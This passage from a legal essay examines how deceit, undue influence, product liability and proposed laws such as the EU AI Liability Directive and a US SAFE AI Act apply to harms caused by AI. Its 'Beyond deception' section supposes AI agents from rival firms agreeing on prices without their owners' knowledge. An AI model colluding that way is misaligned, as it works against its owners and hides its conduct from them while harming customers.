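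These findings bear mainly on the legal requirement of reliance. If a persuasive AI system says something false, the victim can more easily show that she believed it and that her belief was reasonable. But persuasion does not make a statement false. An AI canvasser that triples a charity's income by telling true stories has deceived nobody, so neither deceit nor negligent misrepresentation applies.

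The old doctrine of undue influence might cover some harms from AI, because it lets courts set aside a gift or contract even if nobody lied. If one person placed trust in another and then made a transaction that calls for an explanation, the court will presume that the other abused that trust unless they can show otherwise. Suppose a lonely man has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year, and it persuades him to give £10,000 to the company that runs it. He could argue that he trusted the company through its chatbot. No English court appears to have decided such a case, but accepting his argument would be a smaller step than the one judges took in *Hedley Byrne*.

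The case for new law is stronger when AI combines skill with scale. A champion debater can talk to only one pensioner at a time and usually has little reason to commit fraud. The law could tolerate weak enforcement partly because skilled liars were scarce, and Lessig would call that scarcity part of the architecture. Software that removes it doesn't change what counts as fraud, but may create more cases than police and courts can handle. Easterbrook's remedy was more prosecutors, which would help only if they could reach the offenders.

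### Waiting for a test case

Judges can adapt old law only when people bring cases, and most victims of a chatbot's mistake never will. If a retailer's chatbot misleads 40,000 customers and costs each of them £30, the total loss is £1.2 million, but it isn't worth hiring a lawyer to recover £30. Wong points out that even basic questions can stay open for this reason. For example, English courts have never settled whether the owner of a stolen bicycle can insist on getting it back from the thief or can only claim its value.

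In its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers told the taskforce that uncertainty about causation would make larger claims very risky for law firms, so injured people would struggle to find a lawyer. The cases that might clarify the law would then never start. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce added in its final statement that a court might accept proof that a defendant "materially contributed" to the harm. That may reassure some firms, but courts may decide otherwise.

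Settlements add to the shortage of rulings. For example, neither the Toronto dispute over a BMW nor the FTC's case against Rytr produced one. A company can settle the cases it expects to lose, to avoid creating a precedent, and fight those it expects to win. Reported decisions may therefore favour defendants.

One reply is that the taskforce's guidance may settle some questions before anyone sues, because judges have adopted its earlier statements on other technologies. Wong also expects more valuable disputes as businesses replace employees with chatbots and rely on them for work worth suing over. Claimants can also join together, although this is difficult in cases of deception. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because each person's damages needed separate proof. Misled customers would also have to prove that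 each of them had relied on the statement.

The most convincing reply is that someone other than the victim can bring the case. A consumer association obtained the German ruling against Aesthetify without finding a patient who had lost money, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can similarly act against a misleading chatbot. For small losses, the most useful reform may be to give such bodies more money and wider powers, without changing the definition of a false statement. This would do little for a small business with a large claim, because the consumer statutes do not protect it.

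### What legislators have tried

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have made existing wrongs easier to prove rather than defining new ones. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, and presumed that the company was careless if it refused. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that a company's proven fault caused the AI's harmful output.

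These provisions dealt with the problem of evidence that Smakman and the injury lawyers describe. But a shop's chatbot would not normally have counted as high-risk, so a misled customer would have gained little from the rules on disclosure. She would still have had to prove fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and Ashurst describes the plans as scrapped.

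The EU kept a companion measure, the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it will not compensate someone persuaded by a chatbot to make a bad investment. In Britain, strict liability for defective products probably does not cover pure software. Whittaker thinks this gap may require legislation, and the Law Commission is reviewing it.

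According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a proposed American law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. The Act is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

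Its liability rule targets cases where an AI system causes harm that no human intended, which are the cases the law of deceit handles worst. It also makes the developer responsible, whereas the UKJT expects the firm that deploys a chatbot to answer for its statements. Developer liability could help a supplier misled by a negotiating agent whose owner has no money. The rule would probably not cover a voice-cloning service whose customer uses it for fraud, because the software would have done what its user wanted. Legislators would have to decide whether a false statement counts as an "action" and whether financial loss is enough, because without limits a developer could owe damages for every wrong answer its model gives to anyone.

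Early legislation can also fail to cover the technology that people end up using. In 2018, Parliament passed an Act making insurers pay for accidents caused by self-driving vehicles, years before such vehicles were in ordinary use. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers complained in February 2026 that ministers had still not listed any vehicles under the Act, although partly automated cars were already on the roads. The example supports Easterbrook's warning about legislating for a technology that is still changing.

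### Beyond deception

Fraud is an easy test of old law because it usually involves an identifiable lie, a victim and a sum of money. Other harms from AI lack some of these features.

Some harms are spread so thinly that no victim notices. The Law Commission imagines AI agents from two competing companies agreeing on prices without their owners' knowledge, which might cost each customer a pound or two. The law of deception suggests letting a public authority act without proof of individual loss, but that works only if the conduct is already unlawful. The companion chatbot in Smakman's fourth case may have told no lies and sold nothing, so a consumer regulator would have no misleading sale to act on. A new offence of changing people's political opinions would threaten free speech far more than a law against fraud does.

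Legislators can decide who should pay for a harm even when nobody is to blame. British banks refund victims of payment fraud even if the banks did everything right, and the same approach can work for physical injury. The Law Commission gives the example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures a baby for reasons nobody can discover. The manufacturer might not be negligent, but the family could rely on the existing strict liability for defective products because a robot is a physical product. If an app with the same fault had given the parents dangerous advice, they would probably have to prove negligence, a distinction that is hard to defend when the injury is the same.

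Strict liability works best when losses are small enough to insure or to spread among many customers, as they are under the British refund scheme. Some experts fear that AI could help cause disasters, such as attacks on power grids, that would cost more than any company could pay. Suppose a developer worth £1 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing £50 billion of damage. The expected damage is £500 million, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only £10 million. It has no financial reason to spend £100 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that amount in expected damage.

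If an AI company is bankrupt, courts cannot help the people it harmed by interpreting old rules generously, because the company cannot pay a larger award. Parliament faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Operators of British nuclear sites need a licence, are liable for accidents without proof of fault, and must arrange insurance or other funds in advance, up to a fixed limit. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators and limits on capabilities would likewise be in place before any damage occurred.
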